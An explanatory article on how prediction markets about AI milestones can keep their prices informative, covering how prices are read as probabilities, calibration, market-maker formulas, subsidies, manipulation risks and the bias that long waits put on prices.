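# Designing prediction markets on AI milestones so that their prices stay informative

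## What a prediction market price is, and why AI questions strain it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a stated future event, such as an election result or the release of a new AI model. Usually, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens by a given date and nothing otherwise, while a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't happen by then. One share of each always pays $1 in total, so when YES trades at 30 cents, NO should trade near 70 cents. Economists and journalists commonly read the YES price as a probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that a YES contract priced at 60 cents suggests a market estimate of a 60% chance.

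One argument for reading a market price as a probability is that traders expect to profit by trading against prices they think are wrong. Suppose YES costs 30 cents and a trader puts the chance at 40%. A hundred shares cost $30 and, by the trader's estimate, return $40 on average, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Another trader, who puts the chance at 20%, finds NO cheap at 70 cents and pushes the price down by buying it. A second argument doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If events priced at 30 cents consistently happened 40% of the time, a person could grow rich by buying every 30-cent contract. Traders tend to exploit such errors, but only when the profit is worth the effort and the wait is bearable. Both conditions are doubtful for many AI questions.

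### How a price comes about

On the large exchanges, prices come from an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and a trader who accepts one is a taker. The displayed price may be the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, rather than a price at which anyone has traded. In early November 2026, shortly before the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed a contract for each of several ranges of value. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a trader could buy YES at 68.3 cents or NO at 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7 cents, so the best offers were 5.6 cents apart, and Polymarket displayed their midpoint, 65.5%.

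An order book works badly when few people post offers, as is common for obscure questions. An automated market maker avoids this problem because it is a program that always quotes a price for both YES and NO and sells to anyone who asks. After each purchase, it uses a fixed formula to raise the price of the side the trader bought, so a trader who thinks YES is too cheap can keep buying until the price reaches their own estimate. The program tends to lose money to people who know more than its last price reflected, and a sponsor has to cover the loss, in effect paying for information. The formula determines how large the loss can get and how liquid the market is, meaning how much people can trade before the price moves by a given amount.

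### Where the reading goes wrong

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) asked what the price would be if traders disagreed. His traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected winnings, so each one spends the whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a YES price of 30 cents, a believer with $21 buys 70 YES shares, while a doubter with $21 buys 30 NO shares at 70 cents. Every YES share needs a matching NO share, so there must be three believers for every seven doubters. A price of 30 cents therefore means that traders holding 30% of the money put the chance above 30%. The price does not depend on how far above 30% their estimates are.

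The price therefore need not equal the average belief. If the seven doubters think the event impossible and the three believers put it barely above 30%, the average is about 9%. If the doubters put it just under 30% and the believers are certain, the average is about 51%. The price is 30 cents in both cases.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski's traders are a special case, since people who dislike risk do not stake everything on a small disagreement. If traders value each doubling of their wealth equally (economists call this log utility), the amount each one buys is proportional to the gap between belief and price, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of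 the average belief. The error grew when beliefs were more scattered, and it was largest for prices near zero or one.

That last qualification matters a good deal for AI, where some of the most interesting contracts are on unlikely disasters. For a 3-cent price, Manski's formula allows an average belief anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%. That range is narrow in percentage points, but its top is about 65 times its bottom, a large difference for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract. Someone who stands to lose a job if an AI system arrives early may buy YES as insurance and pay more than the payout they expect on average.

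*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied more bluntly to the first draft of Manski's paper. It argued that defenders of prediction markets need only claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, not that it is the average belief, and that Manski offered no better way of combining what individuals know. This seems right, and Manski himself urged caution in applying his model to real markets. But it leaves open whether prices do predict well, which is an empirical question that can't be answered without defining "good predictor".

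### What makes a price informative

The first part of the definition is calibration, which means that events priced at 30% should happen about 30% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, found that pooled prices were highly calibrated. But pooling can hide miscalibration within subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that the same price corresponded to different probabilities in different subjects. On the exchange Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, and weather events at the same price about 69%.

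The political prices show the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little, so prices bunch toward 50%. Le found that the bunching was stronger when the event was further off. Averaged across subjects, a 30-cent price more than a month before settlement corresponds to a chance of roughly 25%, ignoring any general tilt toward YES or NO. None of Le's six subject groups is AI, and many AI questions take much longer than a month to settle.

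Calibration is also too easy to achieve. If a third of all events of some kind happen, a forecaster who always says 33% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely. So the second part of the definition is sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to zero or one. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compared betting odds on Italian football matches with a statistical model and found nearly identical calibration error, but the odds predicted better because they were sharper.

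The Brier score takes in both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Take three invented contracts, one of which came true:

| Event | Market price | Outcome | Squared gap, market | Squared gap, always saying one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab releases its model by March | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
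| The model tops a chosen leaderboard | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| A rival lab shuts down | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.047 | 0.222 |

The forecaster who always says one third is perfectly calibrated here but still does far worse than the market. Three events are weak evidence, though, because a single surprise can dominate a short record. If the 10% event had also happened, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the market's score would have been 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% to everything.

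Scores on different sets of questions also aren't comparable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 0.12 to 0.18 as a usual range for market crowds. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a score of 0.203 for Polymarket's pre-game prices on 1,136 basketball games, although the prices were so well calibrated that a statistical correction barely improved them. Basketball games are often close, and a good price for a close game is near 50%.

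### Where AI questions trade

Kalshi and Polymarket handle most of the real-money trading. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts. Polymarket runs mainly on a blockchain, a public ledger that identifies traders by wallet address instead of name, and has a smaller, regulated American branch. On Manifold, users write their own questions and trade in play money. Metaculus is often listed with these, but its *Less Noise, More Truth* says the site is not a prediction market. Metaculus users submit probabilities without buying anything, and the site scores each person's record and combines the forecasts into one figure. Its question on when artificial general intelligence will arrive is among its most cited.

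Combined monthly trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*) to $53 billion in July 2026, double the May figure (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's volume alone at about $142 billion for the third quarter, nearly half of it in parlays, which are bets on several outcomes at once. These sums overstate what traders spent. Pew's figures count each contract at its full $1 payout, so a purchase of 1,000 shares at 5 cents adds $1,000 to the volume though the buyer spent $50.

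Very little of this trading concerns AI. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of trading on both exchanges between July 2024 and spring 2026, and AI questions share the rest with weather and other topics. The market on the valuation of Anthropic, one of the most closely watched companies in the world, had drawn $319,365 across all its ranges when the offers were 5.6 cents apart. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that the US midterm elections drew $2.7 billion, about eight thousand times as much. One market doesn't represent all AI markets, but the evidence about accuracy from elections and basketball comes from markets with far more money in them.

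### Why AI questions are harder

For many AI questions, a few people know the answer early. An employee of an AI lab may know a model's release date or test results weeks before the public does. Traders who have non-public information through a job or duty are called insiders. Their trades can make the price more accurate, but they also take money from the traders on the other side. Market makers lose money when they trade against better-informed people, a problem economists call adverse selection, so they quote worse prices or leave when they expect insiders.

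AI outcomes can also be hard to measure. A football match has a score, but a question such as "which company has the best model?" needs a resolution source, the leaderboard, document or body that settles the contract. The source is often a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, and developers can tune a model to the test. Jia and colleagues counted 4,334 disputes for 2.1 million proposed outcomes on Polymarket, about one in 490, but a large part of those markets are on sports results and cryptocurrency prices, which leave little to argue about.

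A contract on what AI will do in 2032 also locks up the buyer's money until then, so a trader who is sure that the price is wrong by five cents may still leave it uncorrected because they have better uses for the cash. A YES share on a catastrophe that destroys the exchange or its customers would be worthless if the catastrophe happened. No sensible person would buy it for the payout, so a low price is not evidence that the risk is low.

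The CFTC raised some of the same problems when it proposed new rules in June 2026. The factors it counted against a contract included a particular risk of manipulation, a lack of clear and objective resolution criteria, and trading by insiders. It was more lenient on sports contracts, partly because leagues have governing bodies and published rules of play. AI milestones have no comparable governing body.

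"Manipulation" here covers three different acts. Price manipulation is trading to move the price away from what the trader believes, as when an investor in a lab buys YES on an early release to make the lab look further ahead. Outcome manipulation is changing the event itself, as when a manager who holds NO shares delays a launch by a week. Source manipulation is distorting the measurement that settles the contract without changing the event, for instance by entering a specially tuned version of a model on the leaderboard. Price manipulators trade at a bad price and should expect to lose money to anyone who notices, whereas the other two kinds of manipulator make their own bets pay off. If traders expect source manipulation, they will price it in, and the contract may then be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the leaderboard but nearly useless as a forecast of what AI can do.

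Whoever sets up a market on AI milestones has five things to decide, and none of them touches only one of these troubles:

- Trader anonymity affects whether insiders dare to trade at all, and whether anyone can catch a person who has fixed the outcome.
- Fees pay for the exchange, but they also make small corrections to the price unprofitable.
- Subsidies, money that a sponsor puts in so that informed people gain by trading, can bring traders to questions too dull or too distant to attract them otherwise. They also add to what a manipulator of the outcome can win.
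- Resolution criteria fix what the price is a forecast of, and how easily someone can distort the source.
- Market-maker design, whether an order book, an automated program or some mixture, determines how far a given sum moves the price and who bears the losses to better-informed traders.

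## How automated market makers and subsidies work in theory

A market on an obscure AI question, such as whether a lab will publish its next safety report by June, may get no trades even if a dozen people know something useful. Theory predicts this when traders think carefully about why someone else would take the other side.

### Why an unsubsidised market can stay empty

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. If traders already hold all the insurance they want, agree on how to interpret evidence, and know that everyone else reasons as well as they do, new private information gives them no reason to trade. This is because the other side's willingness to accept a bet is evidence against taking it.

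In one example, two people consider an even-money bet of one dollar. There are five possible situations, and neither person can tell all of them apart.

| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of YES in it | The YES bettor can tell it is | The NO bettor can tell it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
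| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true situation is 3. The YES bettor, who knows only that it is 3 or 4, puts the chance of YES at two thirds. The NO bettor, who knows only that it is 2 or 3, puts the chance of NO at two thirds. Both want the bet until they consider when the other would refuse it. The NO bettor refuses in situation 1. So if the YES bettor sees "1 or 2" and the NO bettor accepts, the situation must be 2, where YES is a bad bet, and the YES bettor should refuse. By the same reasoning, the NO bettor should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". The YES bettor who sees "3 or 4" can now work out that, of those two, the NO bettor would accept only in situation 3, where the odds are even. Neither bettor expects to gain, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly declines.

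Real markets do attract traders, because people bet for fun, to insure themselves, or because they overrate their own judgement, and better-informed traders profit from their losses. Far fewer of these people bet on benchmark scores than on football matches. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that a person who posts an order in a thin market gives away information with little chance that anyone will accept the order. Few people therefore post orders, which keeps other traders away, and the market can fail.

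Adverse selection forces a market maker to keep a gap between its buying and selling prices even when some traders are uninformed. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying $1, and one in ten of the traders who deal with the maker already knows the outcome while the other nine buy or sell at random. The event then happens 55% of the time when someone buys YES and 45% of the time when someone sells it. To break even, the maker has to charge at least 55 cents for YES and pay no more than 45 cents for it. If half the traders know the outcome, the prices become 75 and 25 cents. In this simple case the gap in dollars equals the informed share of traders, and *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives the same linear relation from general assumptions.

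A gap of 50 cents drives casual bettors away, which raises the share of informed bettors and widens the gap further. Questions about a lab's own plans are especially prone to this, because hardly anyone but the lab's staff cares enough to bet, and a market maker often can't tell whether the person accepting an offer is an insider.

### Hanson's logarithmic rule

A sponsor can get trading started by agreeing to lose money, so that traders as a group can profit. The sponsor needs a way to limit that loss in advance. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) starts from scoring rules, formulas that pay forecasters according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic rule pays a constant plus b times the natural logarithm of that probability, where the sponsor chooses b. A forecaster who cares only about the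 expected payment does best by reporting honestly.

Hanson's design lets anyone replace the current forecast if they agree to pay that forecast's score and receive the score of their own. A person who raises an outcome's probability from r to s therefore receives b ln(s/r) if the outcome happens. When many people revise the forecast in turn, the payments between the first and last forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the total improvement, however many people contributed to it. A trader can also profit without finding anyone to bet against.

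The same rule works as a program that sells shares. Let q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ be the number of shares of each of n outcomes that traders hold. The program keeps track of a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs the trader C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of it:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

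Prices stay between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1, and buying one outcome raises its price and lowers the others.

The sponsor's loss is limited no matter how much people trade. Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b ln n, so traders have paid C(q) − b ln n by the time the market closes. If outcome i happens, the sponsor owes qᵢ dollars and loses qᵢ − C(q) + b ln n. The sum inside the logarithm includes e^(qᵢ/b), so C(q) is never smaller than qᵢ, and the loss can't exceed b ln n.

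Under a logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 100 and two outcomes, the market maker can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.31. To move YES from 50% to 80%, a trader must buy q YES shares such that e^(q/100) = 4, so q is 100 ln 4, or about 138.6. The shares cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = $91.63, an average of 66 cents each, and each pays $1 if the event happens. The trader therefore gains $47.00 if it happens and loses $91.63 if it does not. If the true probability is 80%, the expected gain is $19.27.

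If the correct probability is 50%, a trader who pushes the price from 50% to 80% has an expected loss of $22.31. Someone who knows that 50% is correct can push the price back, with an expected gain of exactly $22.31. The manipulator pays for the correction, and the two trades together cost the sponsor nothing. However, this doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the error and bother to correct it.

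A sponsor who multiplies b by ten multiplies all these sums by ten, because the formulas depend only on the ratio of shares to b.

| | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's largest loss | $69.31 | $693.15 |
| Shares needed to move the price from 50% to 80% | 138.6 | 1,386.3 |
| Cost of those shares | $91.63 | $916.29 |
| Trader's expected gain if 80% is right | $19.27 | $192.74 |
| Trader's expected loss if 50% is right | $22.31 | $223.14 |
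| Price after someone spends $100 on YES | 81.6% | 54.8% |

The last row shows a drawback of a large b. It makes manipulation expensive, but it also limits how far honest traders with little money can move the price. A larger b gives the sponsor a more informative price only if well-informed traders can afford to move it.

The cap of b ln n also holds only if all outcomes start at the same price. Hanson shows that the sponsor's expected cost is lowest when the opening price equals the sponsor's own estimate, but the maximum loss can then be much larger. If a milestone opens at 10% with b = 100, the sponsor loses up to $230.26 if it happens and up to $10.54 if it does not. If 10% is right, the expected cost is at most $32.51, about half the cap for a market that opens at even prices. Someone who runs dozens of markets on unlikely AI events can budget for that average, but a sponsor of one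 market needs a reserve that covers the full $230.26.

The logarithmic form also suits linked questions. A market maker running ten separate yes-or-no markets with b = 100 can lose at most $693.15 in total. A single market on all 1,024 combinations of the ten answers, also with b = 100, has the same cap, 100 ln 1,024. In the combined market, people can bet on whether a lab will release a model if a new law passes, and Hanson proved that this bet doesn't change the price on the law passing. When there are three or more outcomes, no other scoring rule has this property. In the worst case, however, updating the prices can take an impractically long time.

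### Constant-product pricing and payments to makers

Manifold, the play-money site, uses a different formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), which also reports a field experiment on the site, describes it. The program holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, and the price of YES is n/(n + y). When a trader buys YES, the program turns the trader's money into equal numbers of YES and NO shares, adds them to the pool, and gives the trader just enough YES shares to bring the product y × n back to its previous value.

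Suppose a sponsor deposits $100, which creates 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and the program keeps the product of the two share counts at 10,000. A trader who spends $100 on YES raises the pool's NO shares to 200, so the program keeps 50 YES shares and gives the trader 150. The price of YES is now 200/250, or 80%. The sponsor can lose at most the whole deposit. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) gives the example of a $100 pool that trading has left with 10 YES and 1,000 NO shares, which is worth $10 if the answer is YES.

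Shabashev also explains that a sponsor can't put the whole deposit into the pool unless the market opens at 50%. To open at 33%, a sponsor with $100 can put in only 50 of the 100 NO shares and keeps the other 50, which amounts to a bet on NO. Manifold changes the exponents in the formula so that the whole deposit goes into the pool at any opening price.

Chen and Pennock proved that, for a fixed cap on losses, no formula of this general kind gives more liquidity than another at every price. Among the makers they analysed is one that, for two outcomes and an even start, is the constant-product rule under another name. They found the logarithmic rule more liquid near 50% and the other more liquid near the extremes. With equal caps of $69.31, moving the price costs the following:

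| Move | Logarithmic rule | Constant-product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | $91.63 | $69.31 |
| 95% to 99% | $160.94 | $387.54 |
| 1% to 5% | $4.12 | $8.94 |

The formulas imply that the logarithmic rule is more liquid than constant-product pricing between about 14% and 86%. Pushing a price close to certainty is more expensive under constant-product pricing, so Shabashev's complaint that the logarithmic rule makes this expensive is an odd reason to prefer constant-product pricing. His other reasons are better: it is hard to choose a single b for thousands of user-written questions, and ordinary users find a pool of shares easier to understand.

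The bottom row shows that, under either rule, a trader can raise the price of a market on an AI disaster from 1% to 5% for less than $10. Even with ten times the subsidy, this costs less than $100. A sponsor can afford to protect a price near 50%, but protecting a very low price against alarmists takes a much larger subsidy or other traders who watch it closely.

An automated market maker can also set prices by inferring the likely value from each trade. In *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) compared such a program with the logarithmic rule by having people trade on a simulated random walk. The program gave steadier prices and smaller expected losses at similar liquidity, but its losses had no guaranteed limit, which probably rules it out for a public body with a fixed budget.

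The large exchanges use order books instead of automated market makers. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that makers on an order book can revise or cancel their offers when news arrives. An automated market maker, by contrast, keeps selling at the old price until traders move it. A sponsor can also subsidise an order book by paying makers to keep offers close to the middle of the market. Polymarket does this through Liquidity Rewards, which are separate from the rebates it pays makers out of fees.

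Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor pays only if trading raises the price of the true outcome. Its loss is b times the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's final price to its opening price, so it gains if traders move the price the wrong way. Payments to market makers are due whether or not the price improves. Some traders may trade with themselves to collect these payments, and a maker who fears trading against insiders can withdraw just when the information is most valuable. But the payments add to a market in which people already compete to quote, so the same budget may achieve more there.

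Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, point out that ordinary market makers can't practically keep quoting prices on obscure or short-lived events. Most AI milestones are events of this kind, so an automated market maker suits them better, using the logarithmic rule for questions with mid-range probabilities and the constant-product rule for long shots. An order book can take over if regular market makers arrive.

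A weakness of any automated market maker is that it can reward traders more for reacting quickly to news than for forecasting it. Suppose a contract on a model's release opens at 10% with b = 100, forecasters raise it to 30% over several months, and the lab then announces the release. The forecasters make a combined profit of $109.86. The first trader to read the announcement and buy until the price reaches 99% makes $119.39, even though the news would have been widely known a minute later.

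Moallemi and colleagues study how to spread the sponsor's loss over prices and time. They show that a sponsor can set a schedule for adding or removing liquidity so that the expected loss follows a chosen path. Their model assumes that prices move gradually, but lab announcements make them jump. A cruder remedy is to suspend trading before scheduled announcements, although this doesn't help with surprise releases.

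### When informed traders wait or bluff

Hanson's rule rewards honesty from someone who trades only once. Someone who can trade repeatedly may do better by waiting, or by bluffing, which means betting against one's own information to mislead others and then profiting from their mistakes. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (*Gaming Prediction Markets*, 2010) found that the incentive to wait or bluff depends on how the traders' information is related.

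Suppose a model is finished, the question is whether it passes a certain test, and the price is 50%. Two outsiders have each run a trial that points to the right answer 80% of the time. With b = 100, the first to trade expects to gain $19.27. The second expects only $12.65, because the price already reflects much of the same evidence. Each wants to be first, so both trade immediately and honestly. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the trial results are independent given the true answer, this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone.

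Suppose a lab will release a model only if its safety team and its infrastructure team are both ready, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready. The price opens at 25%. A member of one team who trades first expects to gain $21.58 on average. Waiting until someone from the other team has traded honestly raises the expected gain to $34.66, because the two facts together settle the question while one alone may not. Each therefore prefers to trade second. Chen and colleagues proved that immediate honest betting is not an equilibrium when traders' signals are independent of each other and jointly shape the outcome. If trading can continue forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

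Release dates often resemble the second example, since they depend on approvals and deadlines in different parts of a company. Their prices may therefore lag behind what the staff collectively know, even if all of them are free to trade. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the rewards steadily over time, so that traders earn less by waiting and the price approaches the fully informed value at a predictable rate. The drawback on a long contract is that the sponsor pays less for new evidence that only turns up late.

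Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, gives reason to think that traders who delay revealing their information do not withhold it permanently. He showed that the price of any contract in a broad class, called separable, approaches the value implied by everyone's pooled information as trading nears its end. This holds in every equilibrium, both under Hanson's rule and in a more conventional market. Roughly, a contract is separable if, as long as its value remains uncertain, at least one trader may hold a fact that changes their own estimate of that value.

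Contracts that pay if both of two labs release a model by March, or if at least one does, are separable, but a contract that pays if exactly one does is not. Suppose each lab independently has a 50% chance of releasing, and each of two traders knows a different lab's plans. Each trader still sees a 50% chance that exactly one lab will release, so the price can stay at 50% even though the traders together know the answer. Question writers can avoid this problem by asking about each lab separately.

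Ostrovsky's result rests on assumptions that real traders may not meet. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) found that separability can fail after small changes in traders' private information, and they propose a remedy in which traders can acquire further signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) considered traders who dislike betting when they can't estimate the odds precisely, as many people do with AI forecasts. When traders behave this way, prices may not absorb everyone's information, and an uninformed market maker's opening price can influence the final price. They observed both effects in a laboratory experiment.

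The laboratory evidence on strategic timing is mixed. In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) ran markets with Hanson's rule and varied how participants' information fitted together. Prices were more accurate when participants traded in a fixed order than when they could trade at any time. In the fixed-order markets, participants with complementary information, as in the example of the two teams, delayed more and prices improved more slowly, as the theory predicts, but participants did not bluff more. When participants could trade at any time, as on real exchanges, their behaviour did not match the theory's predictions. So a designer should expect some delay on questions about internal plans, but has less reason to design the market to prevent bluffing.

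### Who should pay, and how much

Private funding tends to miss the most useful AI questions, because exchanges earn more from busy markets and the people who would gain most from a good forecast of a dangerous AI capability can read the price for free. This is an argument for government or charitable funding.

There is a precedent for public bodies choosing a prediction market's questions and paying for its platform. Hanson (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describes two projects funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2013, DAGGRE covered about 100 questions at a time on foreign events, and its successor, SciCast, was to cover about 1,000 on science and technology. Neither is a precedent for a real-money subsidy that rewards accurate trades, because DAGGRE did not tie its users' pay to their performance and Hanson's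 plan for SciCast had no pay at all.

The subsidy a market needs depends on the work the sponsor wants people to do. Suppose an expert will study a question only for an expected gain of $1,000, and the work would justify moving the price from 50% to 80%. The expert can expect to earn about 0.193 times b, so b must be about 5,200, and the sponsor can lose at most about $3,600. If the work would instead move the price of an unlikely event from 10% to 20%, the expert can expect to earn only 0.044 times b. The sponsor then needs a b of about 22,500, with an expected loss of up to $7,300 if 10% was right and a maximum loss of about $52,000.

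A single trader who made the event happen could take roughly that worst-case amount from the program. With $52,000 at stake, a sponsor should leave out questions about harms that one employee could cause. A $3,600 prize on a release date is unlikely to make a senior manager delay a product, but it could tempt a junior employee who controls a smaller step.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a sponsor dividing a fixed budget between liquidity, monitoring the news and reviewing settlements, in a market with up to 60 contracts on dataset releases. Making liquidity ideal improved the overall measure of market quality by 0.37 if done first, but by nothing if done last. Better information added 0.09 if it came first and 0.33 if it came last. Information hardly mattered until people could trade on it cheaply, and after that more liquidity added nothing. Paying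 the monitor for each report, instead of for new evidence, raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Because the traders were simulated, the order of spending is more believable than the amounts.

A lab could also fund markets on its own milestones. The subsidy wouldn't favour either answer, since Hanson's rule pays traders for moving the price towards the truth in either direction. If the lab opened a contract at 80% when the right probability was 50%, a trader who moved the price to 50% would make an expected $22.31 per 100 of b. Somebody would probably do so in a busy market, but the price might stay at 80% for weeks in a thin one. A finding by Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis suggests that the opening price can still affect the market price after people have traded.

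The lab could do more harm by funding questions that it expects to come out well, wording them to suit itself, or ending payments to market makers when a price becomes embarrassing. Putting the whole subsidy into an automated market maker at the start removes the last option, provided the rules forbid withdrawing it. An outside body can choose the questions and take the opening price from an independent forecast. Above all, the lab should have no part in settling the contract, because if it can decide the answer, it doesn't need to manipulate the price.

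## What theory says about long waits and catastrophic outcomes

Traders who buy a contract on whether an AI milestone arrives by the end of 2031 pay now and collect, if at all, about five years later. If their stake earns nothing but could earn 4% a year in a savings account, a dollar in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or about 82 cents, today. A trader who is certain that the milestone won't arrive will pay no more than 82 cents for a NO share, which amounts to selling YES at 18 cents or more. If a few enthusiasts buy YES up to 17 cents, no careful trader has a reason to push the price back down, even if all of them think the milestone is impossible.

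The gap grows with the length of the wait and with the return the trader could earn elsewhere. The table gives the highest YES price at which a trader certain of NO still wouldn't buy NO. Ten per cent is roughly the long-run yearly return on large American shares, which are riskier than a savings account.

| Time until the contract pays | If money could earn 4% a year | If money could earn 10% a year |
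|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 2 years | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| 5 years | 17.8% | 37.9% |
| 10 years | 32.4% | 61.4% |

### Why distant prices lean towards 50%

People who believe in YES discount the future too, but the two effects don't cancel because the two sides put up different amounts. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds waiting to Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets. Let b be what a dollar would have grown to by settlement, and p the price of YES. A trader who puts the chance of YES at q buys YES only if q is above pb, buys NO only if q is below 1 − (1 − p)b, and otherwise stays out.

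With a five-year wait and a 4% annual discount rate, b is 1.217. At a YES price of 20 cents, everyone whose estimate lies between 2.7% and 24.3% stays out. The range extends 17 points below the price but only 4 points above it, because a NO buyer must lock up 80 cents and a YES buyer only 20. More potential NO buyers than YES buyers therefore drop out, and the price drifts up. Above 50 cents, more potential YES buyers drop out and the price drifts down. Page and Clemen proved that a little discounting pushes prices towards 50% whenever the distribution of traders' beliefs has a single peak and a fairly ordinary shape.

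They then looked for the effect in 1,787 contracts that ran for about a month or longer on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger in prices recorded more than 100 days before the contract expired. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it returned 9.55% on the later half of the contracts, but a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

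Under the model, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that settles in a year if savings earn 5%, yet people did, and prices very close to 0 or 1 seemed well calibrated. Page and Clemen suspect that the traders left at those extremes enjoy gambling or want to use the price to send a message. Contracts on AI disasters tend to trade at a few cents, so the traders least interested in accuracy may be setting their prices.

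### Newer tests

Le found that prices on Kalshi bunch towards 50% at long horizons, and the same pattern appears on Polymarket in the three subject groups that can be compared across the exchanges. This doesn't establish the cause, since traders might simply misjudge distant events.

Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. Their opening example is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded around 96 cents for months. Traders probably did not believe there was a 4% chance of this happening. A NO buyer at that price earned about 4.2% over most of a year, which is close to what the money could have earned elsewhere.

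They collected Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days, and used the highest prices at each number of days before settlement as the price of a near-certain dollar. From these they estimated the yearly return that traders seemed to demand for waiting, which averaged between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on how strictly they defined "highest". In the raw prices, favourites were underpriced by an extra 1.7 points for every 100 days left until settlement. Correcting for the wait cut that by 48% to 88%, to between 0.9 and 0.2 points.

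Locked-up money probably explains a good part of the bias against distant favourites, but the estimate has a weakness. Gebele and Matthes dropped contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which removes some favourites that went on to lose, and a contract with longer to run has more chances to reverse. Their correction also did little for overall accuracy, lowering the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063 for prices more than 180 days from settlement. Most of the error in distant prices comes from uncertainty about the outcome, which adjusting for interest can't remove.

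A reader could apply the same correction to an AI contract, but the result depends heavily on the annual return that traders require. On a five-year contract, a trader certain of NO would not bet against a YES price of 14% if they required a return of 3.1%, or a price of 28% if they required 6.9%.

An experiment can change the horizon while holding information constant, which price records can't do. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gave ten AI traders $10,000 each, some private evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%, and the option of putting money into a safe asset or a risky one. The event was four days away in half of the 400 sessions and two years away in the other half. Without interest on stakes, the longer wait raised the average pricing error from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, while an economic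 model that Maresca adapted to the same set-up had predicted a bias of about 6 points. However, traders facing the longer wait ended with 17% of their wealth in the contract, compared with 75% when the event was near.

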